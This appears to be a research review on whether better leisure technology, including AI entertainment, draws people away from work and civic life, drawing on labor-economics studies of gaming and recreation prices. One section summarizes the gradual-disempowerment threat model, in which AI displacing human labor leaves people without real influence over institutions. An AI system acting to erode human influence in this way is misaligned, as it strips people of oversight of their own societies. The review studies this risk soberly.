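# Leisure that improves faster than work as a route to gradual human disempowerment

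## The question and the economics of free time

Leisure technology is anything that makes an hour of free time more enjoyable or cheaper to fill, such as television, video games or AI-generated media. Economists have argued since the 1960s that because an hour of work takes time from other activities, the quality of those activities affects how much people are willing to work. Voting, following the news and going to meetings also take time, so better entertainment competes with them too. A newer literature on AI risk argues that people could gradually lose influence over their societies as AI takes over the work those societies now need people to do. Together, these lines of research raise the question of whether AI entertainment (media, games and companions that AI generates or personalizes for free time) could draw enough people out of work and public life to weaken their influence over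 the institutions that govern them.

Suppose a warehouse worker's evenings become much better over a few years, with series that fit the worker's tastes exactly and games that never run out, while the shift and its pay stay the same. Does the worker ask for fewer shifts, or quit? Does the worker still vote in the council election? If millions of people change their habits in this way, does that affect who runs society?

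Companies are already planning for such evenings. Google has filed for a patent on an AI-generated channel of personalized shows that star the viewer, according to Slashdot's *Google Wants To Make a 24/7 AI TV Channel* (2026), which relays a report by the news site 404 Media. The filing does not mean that Google will build the channel. The Financial Times column *Are we about to enter an age of leisure?* describes a talent agent who raised almost $3 billion from investors for live events on the bet that AI will shorten the working week, though the columnist doubts it will.

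### Choosing between work and free time

CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 3 Doing the best you can* gives the example of a student with a 70-day summer break who is offered a shop job at $90 a day. The student works 36 days, earning $3,240, and takes the other 34 off. The first free days are worth far more than $90 each to the student, but later ones are worth less, and at 34 the value of one more has fallen to exactly $90, the pay the student would lose by taking it. Economists call this value the marginal value of leisure, here written q. A person who can choose working hours freely will work up to the point where q equals the wage.

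Now someone gives the student $1,000. A free day still costs $90 in lost pay, but the student can afford more of them and takes 39. This is the income effect. If the wage rises to $130 instead, the student is also richer, which by itself would raise free time to about 41 days. But each free day now costs $130 in lost pay, which brings free time back down to 30 days. This is the substitution effect. It is the larger effect in this example, but it might not be for another student, and we can't tell from theory alone which will be larger.

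Measured income effects are moderate. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites evidence that Swedish lottery winners earn about ten cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income. In the paper's model, a 1% rise in consumption lowers the hours people choose to work by about 0.3% at a fixed wage.

Suppose new games and shows make each of the student's free days worth 10% more, a change the textbook example leaves out. With 34 days off, another free day is now worth $99 to the student, but the shop still pays $90 a day, so the student takes more days off until the value of another falls back to $90. To keep the student working the original 36 days, the shop would have to pay about $99 a day. In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2021) derive the general rule that the wage must rise by the same percentage as q to keep hours constant.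 Their result leaves out the income effect by holding fixed the value a person places on extra wealth.

Many people cannot choose their hours, only whether to take a job. Their choice depends on their reservation wage, the lowest wage at which they will take the job. In the same model, a 1% rise in q raises the reservation wage by 1% or slightly more.

This gives "leisure improves faster than work" a definite meaning: the value of a free hour, measured at the hours a person now works, rises by a larger percentage than the wage. The effect on work is then roughly

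percentage change in hours ≈ φ × (percentage change in wage − percentage change in q)

where φ is the Frisch elasticity, the percentage change in hours for a 1% change in the wage with the value of extra wealth held fixed. If q rises by 10%, the wage by 4% and φ is 0.5, hours fall by 3%. If both rise by 10%, the formula gives no change at all. The higher wage still makes people richer, though, and the income effect may then cut hours by itself. So a long decline in working hours does not show that entertainment caused it.

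### Enjoyment as something people produce

The idea that free time can become more productive comes from Becker (1965), whose *A Theory of the Allocation of Time* described the household as a "small factory" that combines bought goods with its members' own time. Seeing a play takes actors, a script, a theatre and the playgoer's evening. Its full cost is the ticket plus whatever the playgoer could have earned in those hours. An expensive night-club uses a lot of money per hour, while reading a book uses very little. AI entertainment at home looks like a more extreme case than reading, since its full cost is almost entirely forgone earnings.

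Becker noted that people often forgo less pay by taking time off in the evening or at the weekend, because many firms are closed. The warehouse worker at home at seven in the evening may have no shift to give up. Better entertainment may therefore first take time from other pastimes, sleep or a branch meeting, and take time from paid work only later, when the worker next decides about overtime or a change of job.

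In Becker's model, technology can make consumption time more productive, as it does working time. His examples were supermarkets, cars and telephones. When an hour of free time yields more, pastimes that use a lot of time become cheaper relative to everything else, so people shift towards them and work fewer hours. An income effect pushes the other way. People who get more out of their time are better off and want more of most things, including things that only wages can buy, so they work more. If working time and consumption time improve at the same rate, the substitution effects cancel. Becker thought that working time had probably improved faster, because of the division of labor and economies of scale. The worry about AI entertainment depends on consumption time improving faster, at least for some people.

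Better entertainment does not necessarily make an extra hour of it more valuable. Someone who gets a whole evening's pleasure from one excellent hour may have less use for a second. In Aguiar and colleagues' model, if people tire of free time quickly enough, an improvement lowers q and they work more. Whether better entertainment draws people away from work therefore depends on whether a pastime can fill more and more hours without becoming dull, which has to be measured.

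### Who would stop

Existing estimates of q give some sense of who is close to preferring free time to work. For *Labor Supply and the Value of Non-Work Time* (2019), Mas and Pallais advertised real temporary work-from-home jobs in 80 large American metropolitan areas in 2017. They asked each applicant to choose between two versions of a job that differed by five hours a week, and they varied the pay at random. Unemployed applicants, who could expect to earn about $13.93 an hour, valued an hour of free time at an average of $4.80 when going from 5 to 10 hours of work a week, $8.95 from 20 to 25 hours, and almost $22 from 40 to 45. The free time they would give up for a 40-hour week was worth 58% of their expected pay before tax. The applicants were mostly women, but a separate survey of a nationally representative panel gave a similar figure, 61%.

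On these numbers, the free time a person gave up by working 40 hours a week instead of 30 was worth about $13.30 an hour, just under the wage. If free time became 10% better, those hours would be worth about $14.70 each, just over the wage, so a person who could set their own hours would work a little less. But the average value over all 40 hours would rise only from about $8.10 to $8.90, still well below the wage, so someone who had to choose between 40 hours and none would still take the job. The people who would leave are those whose reservation wage is already close to what they can earn, either because their pay is low or because someone else covers their rent.

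The simple model also assumes that people work only for the pay, but most people get more from work than that. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. A majority said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120% of it. Only 26% valued their work mainly for pay and benefits. Of that group, 79% said they would turn to leisure or travel if they no longer worked and still had an income, whereas most of those who work for its own sake would volunteer or care for others. These answers are hypothetical, and they concern money, so they are better evidence about the income effect than about the effect of better entertainment. Still, they suggest that better leisure would draw some people away from work more than others, and that for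 many it would have to be much better before they gave up their job.

When leisure improves, an employer who is short of staff can raise wages to compete with it. Voting and reading about the council budget are unpaid, and nothing automatically makes them more attractive to match. Civic participation might therefore fall even if working hours hardly change. However, voting takes little time and many people regard it as a duty, so the size of any effect is an empirical question.

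### From free time to influence

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people step by step, without a sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people steer these systems explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labor and cooperation to function. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that Western states have treated their people well because they needed them: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a form of disempowerment in which people stay numerous and prosperous but have no real say over where civilization goes and no realistic way to regain it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes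 such scenarios as a group.

For better entertainment to contribute to this outcome in a way that people have reason to regret, five things would have to hold:

1. Better entertainment lowers work. The difficulty is to tell people who work less because games improved from people who play more because they lost a job.
2. It lowers civic participation, meaning voting, following public affairs, and taking part in associations and local life.
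3. People are not simply better off for it. Economists often assume revealed preference, that what people choose shows what is better for them, and on that view a shorter working week with better evenings is a gain. The picture changes if people have a self-control problem and use the technology more than their own considered judgement would favor.
4. The effect carries over to AI. Nearly all the long-run evidence concerns television, games and the internet, and AI entertainment might draw new hours out of the day or merely replace other screens.
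5. Less work and less participation mean less influence over institutions.

A population could enjoy every step of the shift toward leisure and still end up with less power. Whether people think they are better off would then affect how much the loss matters and how hard anyone would try to prevent it.

### Withdrawal and displacement

People can leave work through withdrawal, when they choose not to work though employers would still hire them at the going wage, or through displacement, when employers no longer need them. Economists would call withdrawal a fall in labor supply and displacement a fall in labor demand.

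Withdrawal and displacement can look alike from outside, since in both cases people work less and spend more time on screens. Becker pointed out that unemployed workers watch television and go fishing because their time would earn them little. Around the 2008 recession, for example, young American men's market work fell by nearly four hours a week, about 10%, while their computer leisure rose by an hour. Aguiar and colleagues attribute only a small part of that fall to better leisure technology and almost all of it to other factors, such as weaker demand for workers. Over the longer period from 2004 to 2017, they estimate that better games and computers lowered young men's hours by about 2%. Wages can help to distinguish the two because, other things equal, withdrawal makes workers scarce and pushes pay up, while displacement pushes it down.

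The literature on gradual disempowerment is mostly about displacement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, describes the mechanism as AI outcompeting people and pushing them out of their roles. Choosing not to work affects people's power differently. Workers who stay at home while employers are still hiring keep some bargaining power, because they can come back and employers would pay to have them. They lose that power once the vacancies disappear. A firm that cannot find staff has more reason to automate, and a worker who wants to return five years later may find that the job no longer exists.

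Displacement may also lead people to withdraw from work. In Jacobs's survey, people who thought AI was more likely to automate their job would give it up for a smaller guaranteed income. The income they asked for fell by two to four percentage points of salary for each standard deviation increase in perceived threat. Jacobs cautions that the survey cannot establish the direction of causation, and pessimists may simply ask for less.

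## Time diaries: video games and young men's work

In the best-known attempt to separate withdrawal from displacement, Aguiar and colleagues set out to measure how much of the fall in work among American men in their twenties came from better games and computers. Between the 2000 and 2018 rounds of a large government employment survey, these men's annual working hours fell by 10.9%, compared with 7.5% for men aged 31 to 55. During the same years, the younger men began to spend much more time on video games.

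Their main source is the American Time Use Survey, in which respondents account for the whole previous day in 15-minute intervals. They compared 2004–7 with 2014–17 and excluded full-time students under 25 so that rising college attendance would not be mistaken for a withdrawal from work.

Young men's paid work fell by 1.8 hours a week between the two periods, from 38.4 to 36.6, while their leisure rose by 2.3 hours, from 61.1 to 63.4. Leisure here includes sleep, meals and personal care beyond a basic seven hours a day. Recreational computing, which covers games, social media, browsing, chatting and personal email, rose from 3.3 hours a week to 6.1, and games made up 1.8 hours of that increase. The paper reports the rise in recreational computing as 60%, but that figure is a difference in logarithms, and the ordinary percentage increase is about 83%. The survey has only one code for games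 of every kind, so the paper acknowledges that it may have found "a Scrabble boom, as opposed to a video game boom."

Computing time changed less for other groups. Women in their twenties added 1.1 hours a week, older women added 0.4 and older men added none. Young men slept more and watched 1.6 fewer hours of television a week, a category that includes Netflix and YouTube.

Each person's diary covers only one day, so the averages are noisy. The fall of 1.8 hours in young men's work has a standard error of 1.0, so it is barely distinguishable from no change in the diaries alone. The employment survey is much larger and shows a steeper fall, of 2.7 hours a week. It also shows that the share of young men who did not work at all during the year rose from about 8% in 2000 to nearly 15% in 2015, according to the 2017 draft by Aguiar and colleagues.

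Timing can't settle what caused this, because the Great Recession began while gaming was expanding. Consoles that let people play together online came out in 2005 and 2006, the game industry's revenue grew by about half between 2006 and 2009, and *World of Warcraft* reached 10 million subscribers by 2010. The authors considered comparing regions by when broadband arrived, but it had already reached every metropolitan area before their diaries began, so they used a model instead.

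### Separating better games from spare time

A man who loses his job has more free time, and he will probably spend some of it on games even if games haven't improved. To measure the effect of better games, researchers first need to know how much gaming rises when free time rises for reasons unrelated to the quality of games. A leisure Engel curve shows how the time people spend on one activity changes with their total free time. It is named after the curves economists use to relate income to spending on particular goods. An activity is a leisure luxury if the time spent on it grows by a larger percentage than total free time.

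In the model, the enjoyment a person gets from h hours of a pastime is

enjoyment = (θh)^(1 − 1/η) / (1 − 1/η)

where θ is the quality of the pastime and η measures how slowly people tire of it. The formula implies that 1% more time in a pastime lowers the value of the next hour by 1/η percent. If η is 3, then 10% more gaming makes another hour of gaming about 3% less valuable. If η is 0.9, as it roughly is for sleep in the paper's estimates, 10% more sleep makes another hour about 11% less valuable.

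People gain by switching between pastimes until the last hour of each is worth the same. Now suppose total free time grows by 1%. The value of the last hour falls by the same percentage in every pastime, and each one expands until its own last hour has lost that much value. The pastimes that people tire of slowly have to expand the most. The elasticity of the Engel curve, written β, is therefore

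β = η / η̄

where η̄ is the average of η over all pastimes, weighted by the time each one takes. A pastime with β above 1 is a leisure luxury.

Better quality also adds hours to a pastime, provided η is above 1. To separate this from the effect of more free time, the authors compare computing with sleep, meals and personal care, whose technology they assume stayed the same. When free time grows and nothing improves, computing should grow by β(computing)/β(sleep) percent for each 1% that sleep grows. They put any growth beyond that down to better technology:

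shift from technology = % change in computing − [β(computing) / β(sleep)] × % change in sleep

This comparison works whether people choose their working hours or employers set them, because it assumes only that people choose how to divide their leisure time.

The next step is to find how better technology changes q, the marginal value of leisure. For a 1% improvement in the quality of a pastime that takes up a share s of free time,

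% change in q = s × (βε − 1) / ε

where ε is the percentage by which people would cut their total leisure if an hour of it became 1% more expensive. Better entertainment can also lower the value of a further free hour, and the formula shows exactly where the line falls: an improvement raises q only when β × ε is greater than 1. With the authors' values, β × ε is about 2.95 for young men's computing and 0.90 for sleep. A better mattress would thus slightly lower the value of another free hour, and its owner would work a little more.

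### Estimating the curve

Estimating β requires differences in free time that are unrelated to a taste for games. The recession created some, because work fell far more in some industries and states than in others. The authors grouped respondents by age, sex, education, industry, region and period, and averaged the diaries within each group. Averaging also deals with the problem that most people do not play on any given day. This gave 281 groups of young men, containing 6,780 people in total.

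They then estimated how the share of leisure a group spent on each pastime varied with the group's total leisure. A group with 10% more leisure than another spent about 1.2 percentage points more of it on computing, compared with an average share of 7.8%. That makes β 2.48 (standard error 0.42), so a 1% rise in young men's leisure goes with a rise of about 2.5% in their computing. The β for television was 1.19, for sleep and personal care 0.76, and for socializing 0.46.

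The paper's table of estimates gives a β for computing of 1.44 for older men, 1.81 for young women and 1.43 for older women, although its text gives slightly different values. Computing is therefore a leisure luxury for all four groups, and most of all for young men, though the gap between young men and young women is small enough to be due to chance.

The estimates assume that groups with a lot of free time do not also have an unusual liking for games. If the groups with the most free time were also the keenest on games, the curve relating gaming to free time would be too steep. The estimates would then attribute too much of the rise in gaming to free time and too little to technology, which would make the effect on work look too small. If those groups liked games less than others did, the effect on work would look too large.

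Adding controls for industry lowers young men's elasticity from 2.48 to 1.53, mainly because men who have been out of work for at least a year have no industry code, and these men have a lot of free time and spend much of it at computers. With a lower elasticity, technology must explain more of the rise in computing, so the estimated increase in q rises from 2.5% to 3.1%. The paper therefore calls its main estimate conservative. But an elasticity of 1.53 is close to the figures for other groups without those controls, which weakens the claim that computing is a special luxury for young men.

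### The calculation

The main result follows in three steps.

1. Young men's sleep, meals and personal care rose by 6.7%. The ratio of the two elasticities is about 3.3, so without better technology computing would have risen by 3.3 × 6.7, or about 22.1%. It actually rose by 60.4%, which leaves 38.3% for better technology.
2. Computing took 7.8% of young men's leisure, and ε is 1.19. Multiplying 38.3% by 0.078/1.19 gives a 2.5% rise in the value of a free hour.
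3. The Frisch elasticity is 0.86. Multiplying it by 2.5% gives a fall of 2.2% in hours worked, at a given wage.

Aguiar and colleagues estimated ε by comparing what an hour is worth to people of different ages with how much leisure they have at each age. Two of them had worked out the value of an hour in an earlier study, using shopping records to measure how much people of different ages gain by hunting for lower prices. The Frisch elasticity comes from a survey of earlier research, and is the sum of 0.54 for changes in the hours of people with jobs and 0.32 for changes in whether people have a job.

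Better games and computers would explain a 2.2% fall in young men's working hours, or about 50 minutes a week. In the diaries, young men's hours fell by 4.5% and older men's by 1.5%, so this would be nearly half of young men's decline and nearly three-quarters of the difference between the two groups. The three-quarters figure assumes that employers would hire any number of young men at the going wage. If they would not, some of the shift would show up as higher wages instead of lower hours.

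| Group | Computing, hours a week (2004–7 to 2014–17) | Engel elasticity | Shift from technology | Change in q | Implied change in hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men 21–30 | 3.3 to 6.1 | 2.48 | +38.3% | +2.5% | −2.2% |
| Men 31–55 | 2.1 to 2.1 | 1.44 | −8.2% | −0.3% | +0.2% |
| Women 21–30 | 1.5 to 2.6 | 1.81 | +32.1% | +1.0% | −0.8% |
| Women 31–55 | 1.6 to 2.0 | 1.43 | +3.8% | +0.1% | −0.1% |

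The shift is nearly as large for young women as for young men. It affects young women's work less, mainly because computing takes up only 3.6% of their leisure.

The estimate fits total hours better than it fits the number of men without jobs. The part of the Frisch elasticity that measures whether people work at all is only 0.32, which implies that better games reduced young men's employment by about 0.8%. In the diaries, the employed share fell from 88.3% to 85.5%, or about 3.2%, so games would account for about a quarter of the drop. Yet much of the gap that opened between young and older men came from young men who did no work at all.

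The method does not attribute every fall in work to better games. In a check on the years around the 2008 recession, when employers were plainly cutting jobs, it attributed only about a tenth of the fall in young men's hours to better computer leisure.

### How far the estimate could move

The 2.2% estimate has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval is about 0.4% to 4%. This interval reflects only sampling error and assumes the model is correct.

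The second step of the calculation uses a shortcut. It assumes that ε equals η̄, the average rate at which people tire of individual pastimes. The authors made a separate estimate of η̄ from the falling prices of computers and games, and got 0.73. They call it a rough guide. The implied fall in young men's hours for different combinations is:

| | η̄ = 0.73 | η̄ = 1.0 | η̄ = 1.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
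| ε = 0.73 | 3.5% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| ε = 1.0 | 4.7% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| ε = 1.19 | 5.2% | 2.9% | 2.2% |

If the paper's measurements of 1.19 for ε and 0.73 for η̄ are both right, the implied fall in young men's working hours is 5.2%. That is more than their hours actually fell, and would mean that other forces had pushed them up. It seems more likely that at least one of the measurements is wrong.

The estimate also depends on the choice of sleep as the benchmark. Recorded sleep rose in every group over the period, perhaps partly because of how the survey codes time in bed, and a separate health survey found no such rise. Under the alternative assumption that the average quality of all leisure other than computing stayed the same, the estimated fall in hours is 3.4%.

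With sleep as the yardstick, the same formula implies that young men's television viewing should have risen by about 10%, since their sleep rose by 6.7%. Their viewing instead fell by about 10%. Taken literally, this means that television became much worse during the decade in which streaming spread, and that this lowered the value of a free hour by about 4.5%, more than computing raised it. Either the rise in sleep is misleading, or games replaced some television, which the model rules out by treating pastimes as independent of one another.

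Aguiar and colleagues looked for evidence that gaming replaces television and found little. On days with major televised sport, such as the Olympics or the football playoffs, people watched about 11 minutes more television, and their gaming did not change. Groups that spent more time at computers also spent slightly more of their remaining leisure on television. But a man who still plays his game on the night of a big match may, over ten years, have replaced nightly television with nightly games. In *Xboxes and Ex-workers?*, Kimbrough (2019) used the same diaries and found that among people in their twenties, television time fell by more than gaming time rose. If games mainly displace another screen, they raise the value of free time by less than the model implies.

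The estimate also holds fixed the value a person places on extra money. In the 2017 draft, Aguiar and colleagues also considered a case in which young men spend exactly what they earn. In that case, a man who works less has less to spend, so each extra dollar matters more to him and he has a stronger reason to keep working. This assumption halved the draft's estimate, from 3.0% to 1.5%. The published paper does not report this case, but if the same ratio applied, its estimate of 2.2% would fall to about 1.1%.

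The paper favors the larger figure because young men did not seem to be living on less. Spending in households with young men had hardly fallen relative to spending in other households. Non-employed young men also became more likely to live with a parent or close relative, with the share rising from 46% in the early 2000s to 67% in 2012–15.

### Better games or changed attitudes

In *Explaining the Decline in the US Employment-to-Population Ratio*, Abraham and Kearney (2020) reviewed possible causes of falling employment in the United States and placed leisure technology among those that the evidence could not yet settle. They thought the proposed mechanism deserved attention but objected that the estimates rest on "a good many unverifiable modeling assumptions." No event gave better games to some young men and not to others, so separating cause from effect depends entirely on the model.

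The main alternative explanation that Aguiar and colleagues consider is a change in social norms. Perhaps it became more acceptable for a man of 24 to be out of work, live with his parents and play games all afternoon, which would produce much the same diaries. They state that their method counts any change in the average taste for a pastime as a change in its technology, so it can't distinguish the two. The difficulty shows in their results for older men. A man of 40 could buy the same console as a man of 25, yet they estimate that computer technology improved by 38% for younger men and got slightly worse for older men.

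Abraham and Kearney point out that games were available to all men, so anyone who attributes the change in younger men's behavior to technology has to explain why older men's behavior did not change. The Engel curves offer a partial answer. Older men spend less of their leisure on computing, and their computing time rises less when they have more leisure, but the curves don't show why the age groups differ. The new online games may have suited younger players better, or older men may have felt more shame about playing them while out of work.

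The distinction matters more for predicting the future than for the size of the effect. If free time became more attractive because attitudes changed, young men would still have chosen to withdraw from work, but further improvements in entertainment would not necessarily lead more of them to do so.

Kimbrough looked for evidence that would favor changing norms over better technology as the explanation for the rise in gaming. Better games should increase play among all young men, whereas a weaker stigma should mainly affect those who are not working. Gaming rose only modestly among employed men and much more among students and non-employed men. The rise was also concentrated among men living with their parents. In 2004–6, men in their twenties played about two hours a week whether or not they lived with their parents. By 2015–17, those living with their parents played more than six hours a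 week, and the others less than three.

Neither pattern is decisive. Aguiar and colleagues would also predict a larger rise among men without jobs, because a leisure luxury should grow most among people with the most free time. Free room and board from parents would allow a man who likes games to turn down a job. But young women also became much more likely to live with relatives during this period, and they did not take up games to the same extent.

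Kimbrough's evidence on men who had just left a job is a bigger problem for the technology account. Respondents give their employment status in two interviews a few months apart, so we can identify those who stopped working in between. From 2010 to 2017, employed men in their twenties played games for an average of 3.0 hours a week. Men who had recently left both their job and the labor force played for 4.1 hours, a difference that could be due to chance. Men who had been out of the labor force for longer played for 10.4 hours. If games had pulled men out of their jobs, we would expect them to start playing heavily soon after leaving. Kimbrough concludes that they left for other reasons, most likely a fall in demand for their work.

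This counts against the idea that games drew large numbers of young men out of work. It is weaker evidence against the 2.2% estimate, which implies that games reduced employment by less than one job in a hundred. An effect that small would be hard to detect in a small sample of job-leavers. Games could also act mainly by keeping men out of work longer after they lose a job, or by leading them to take fewer shifts. Long-term non-employed men do play the most, but the averages don't show whether games kept them at home or whether they had run out of other things to do.

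### The case for weaker demand

In their 2017 draft, Aguiar and colleagues found that the real wages of younger and older men moved closely together from 2000 to 2015, while their hours diverged. The pattern remained after they adjusted for changes in who was working. If employers had simply stopped wanting young men, one would expect young men's pay to have fallen relative to older men's. In a 2016 draft focused on less-educated young men, Aguiar and colleagues argued that the fall in hours was too large for ordinary responses to wages to explain.

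Equal wage trends are useful evidence against the idea that demand fell more for young men, but they do not rule out demand as a cause. Young men may respond more strongly to the same fall in pay. They also have more to gain from a job that leads to a better one, and the 2017 draft cites two other studies which suggest that this gain has shrunk. A 22-year-old who no longer expects experience to pay off has less reason to take a dull job, regardless of what games are available. Wage trends also provide little direct evidence about men whom nobody would hire.

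The draft also replies with evidence from happiness surveys. Men who had lost good opportunities would presumably be less satisfied with life, but young men's reported happiness rose during the 2000s, while older men's fell along with their employment. This is consistent with leisure having improved, but also with being out of work having become less shameful.

Aguiar and colleagues are more cautious about demand in the published paper than the argument over it might suggest. They say their approach leaves room for other causes, and point readers to Abraham and Kearney's review and to a 2019 article by Ariel Binder and John Bound on the worsening job prospects of less-educated men. They estimate that better leisure reduced the hours young men were willing to work by 2.2%, and weak demand could have caused the rest of the fall. Demand also affects how much that reluctance reduces actual hours.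 A better video game does not reduce the hours of an unemployed man who would accept any job he was offered. The people who respond are those already close to their reservation wage, and there are more of them when wages stagnate, as they did in the 2000s. Aguiar and colleagues suggest that better television in the 1970s and 1980s may have had a similar effect that went unnoticed because demand for workers was rising.

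How non-employed young men spent their time also fits a mixture of causes. Between 2004–7 and 2012–15, their recreational computing rose by 4.3 hours a week, but their total leisure fell by nearly 5 hours and their time on study and job search rose by 4.7. This is partly because different men were out of work in the later years, many of whom might have had jobs in a better economy. Still, the typical non-employed young man was both playing more and trying harder to find work or qualify for it.

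The Week's *The great video game scare of 2017* raised two further objections. Young men's employment was already recovering by then, even though games had not become worse. In Japan, where games are presumably also popular, the employment rate had risen slightly since 2000, while young American men's had fallen by about 10 percentage points. Both are good reasons to reject games as the main cause of the fall, but they do not rule out an effect of 2%, which a strong recovery or a shortage of workers could easily hide.

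### Testing the account after 2017

Aguiar and colleagues' employment figures end with the 2018 survey, and Kimbrough's diaries end in 2017. By then, both young and older men's working hours had risen every year since 2011 but were still below their 2007 levels. If the account is right, it should also fit later years.

Computing took 9.6% of young men's leisure in 2014–17. If technology improved as much in the following decade as in the previous one, the paper's formula gives a rough estimate that the value of their free time would rise by 3.1% and their working hours would fall by 2.7%, or a little under 0.3% a year. An effect of that size is hard to see in employment figures alone. The 2008 recession cut young men's hours by 10% in two years, and the 2020 pandemic changed both hiring and the use of free time within weeks.

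Combining time diaries with wage data would make a better test. If the account is right, young men's gaming should keep growing faster than their total free time can explain, and their working hours should fall further behind older men's while their pay keeps pace. It would count against the account if gaming levelled off while the gap in hours kept widening, or if gaming kept rising while the gap closed.

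Researchers can now follow the first generation of online players into middle age, since a man who was 25 in 2008 is now in his forties. If that generation grew up with a different attitude to work and games, as Abraham and Kearney suggest is possible, its members should have kept some of it. The early evidence does not suggest that they have. Kimbrough found that men born after 1985 played more in their early twenties than those born just before them, but most of the difference had gone by the age of 25.

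## Prices, long-run hours and models of growth

The fall in young men's hours is a small part of a much longer decline. Employed Americans worked more than 3,000 hours a year in 1900 and work about 2,000 now. In Western Europe, Canada and Australia, hours per worker have been falling since at least 1870. Entertainment also became much cheaper during the twentieth century. If cheaper entertainment caused even a modest part of the decline, leisure technology affects whole populations, not only men in their twenties.

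In *Cheap Thrills*, Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2020) measured both trends. American prices for recreation, including televisions, toys, sports equipment, pets and cinema tickets, have fallen by about 60% since 1901, adjusted for inflation. After accounting for better quality, a television costs about a thousandth of what it did in the 1950s. In today's money, a ticket to a silent film in 1919 cost about as much as a month of streaming.

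The trend in hours is harder to read because women moved into paid work. Paid hours per American adult fell from about 1,750 a year in 1900 to about 1,200 today, but all of that fall came before 1960. After that, men's hours kept falling while women's rose. If we add housework, shopping and most childcare to paid work, men worked 502 fewer hours a year in 2017 than in 1965, and women worked 416 fewer.

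Other countries show similar trends. Kopytov and colleagues collected at least 15 years of price data for each of 42 countries. Recreation became cheaper relative to other goods in all of them, hours per worker fell in 39, and hours per person fell in 33.

### Cheaper recreation and higher wages

In their model, a household chooses its working hours and divides its spending between recreation and everything else. As in Becker's account, people combine recreation goods with free time, so cheaper goods can make free time more attractive. The model assumes that wages, prices and hours each change at a steady rate, and otherwise places almost no restrictions on the household's tastes.

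They then compare average growth rates across 41 of the countries, asking whether hours fell faster where recreation prices fell faster. Averaging their two main estimates gives

% change in hours ≈ constant − 0.44 × (% change in wage) + 0.24 × (% change in recreation prices)

Wages rose by an average of 2.45% a year in these countries, which by this formula lowered hours by 1.08% a year. Recreation prices fell by 1.48% a year, which lowered hours by another 0.36% a year. Cheaper recreation therefore accounted for about a quarter of the combined effect. Earlier estimates for the United States, which Kopytov and colleagues cite, range from 7% for 1900–1950 to a quarter for 1900–1961.

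The two effects add up to a fall of about 1.4% a year, but hours per person actually fell by only 0.32% a year. The constant in the formula makes up the difference, and the authors attribute much of it to women's entry into paid work. The estimated effect of cheaper recreation is slightly larger than the whole decline, so it is hard to say what share of the decline it caused.

To avoid this problem, they look at American men, whose hours per person have fallen by about 0.25% a year since 1979. Men's median weekly earnings hardly changed in that time, so the authors assume wages had no effect. Recreation prices fell by 0.70% a year, which would explain about 70% of the fall in hours. As with young men, though, flat earnings do not rule out weaker demand for their work.

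The estimated effect of recreation prices is also more robust than that of wages. When the authors simply regress the growth of hours on the growth of wages and recreation prices, the price effect remains, but the wage effect is close to zero in most versions. The wage effect appears only when they add data on consumption, which grows less than one for one with wages across countries. In their model, this means people took part of their higher pay as free time. The comparison of the two effects therefore relies heavily on the model. Adding the price of household appliances and furniture, which affects how long housework takes, lowers the recreation coefficient from 0.24 to about 0.15.

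### Unequal leisure

Americans with little education have gained the most leisure since 1985, although their wages have grown the least. If higher pay were the main reason people work less, we would expect the opposite.

Kopytov and colleagues offer an explanation based on what different people do for fun. Young people without a high-school diploma spend a large share of their recreation budget on audio and video equipment, whose real price has fallen by 60% since 1980. Older graduates spend more on club memberships, lessons and admissions, whose price has risen by about 20%.

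A simple comparison could mislead, because losing a job may itself lower the average price of the recreation a person buys, for example if they watch more television and spend less on concerts. To avoid this, the authors predict each group's price changes from what it bought in 1980–88, before the period they study. They predict wage changes similarly, from the industries in which people in each group and area worked in 1980.

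| | Aged 25–34, no high-school diploma | Aged 50–64, more than a college degree |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked in 1990 | 1,153 | 1,718 |
| Hours worked in 2016 | 1,111 | 1,743 |
| Change in real wage | +1% | +14% |
| Change in price of their recreation | −42% | −26% |

The older group worked 49% more than the younger group in 1990 and 57% more in 2016. The estimated model gives a gap of 59% for 2016. Without the change in recreation prices, it gives 44%, so the gap would have narrowed since 1990.

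This is better evidence than the comparison of countries. It covers 10,469 combinations of place, age and education, but prices differ only between 15 groups defined by age and education, because the study has no local recreation prices. Anything else that reduced work among less-educated people after 1990 could therefore look like an effect of cheap televisions. The result remained after controls for manufacturing employment, offshoring and disability. The timing also fits an effect of recreation prices, since the hours of the two education groups fell together until about 1985, and the prices of recreation goods and services moved together until the early 1980s. But the wages of more- and less-educated workers began to diverge in the 1980s too, so the timing also fits weaker demand for less-educated workers.

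### The income effect as a rival explanation

Working hours could have fallen for a century even if entertainment had never improved. In *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, Boppart and Krusell (2020) report that hours fall by a little under 0.5% a year across countries and over history. They attribute this to rising productivity, whose income effect slightly outweighs its substitution effect. They regard the flat American trend after the Second World War, which led many economists to assume that hours stay constant, as an exception.

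In slides under the same title, Boppart, Krusell and Olsson (2017) express the idea in one line:

hours next year / hours this year = (1 + productivity growth)^(−v)

where v is a fixed feature of people's tastes. If productivity grows by 2% a year and v is 0.2, hours fall by about 0.4% a year. People's tastes stay the same throughout, and so does the quality of their leisure.

An income effect could produce the trend, but it is harder to show that it did. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Leisure Gains from International Trade*, Velasquez (2024) uses trade as an outside source of changes in income. Countries that gained more income from trade cut their hours more, and greater openness to trade explains 7% of the fall in hours per worker in high-income countries between 1950 and 2014. Other sources of income growth could have had the same effect. But trade also made televisions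 and consoles cheaper, so part of its effect on hours may have come through better leisure.

If the income effect is the main reason people work less, hours should fall fastest where pay rises fastest and stop falling where pay stagnates. If better leisure technology is the main reason, hours should fall among the people whose pastimes improve most, even if their pay doesn't rise. The pattern among Americans since the 1980s fits leisure technology better, although weak demand for less-educated workers could also produce it. The nineteenth-century decline in hours fits the income effect better, because it came long before radio and television.

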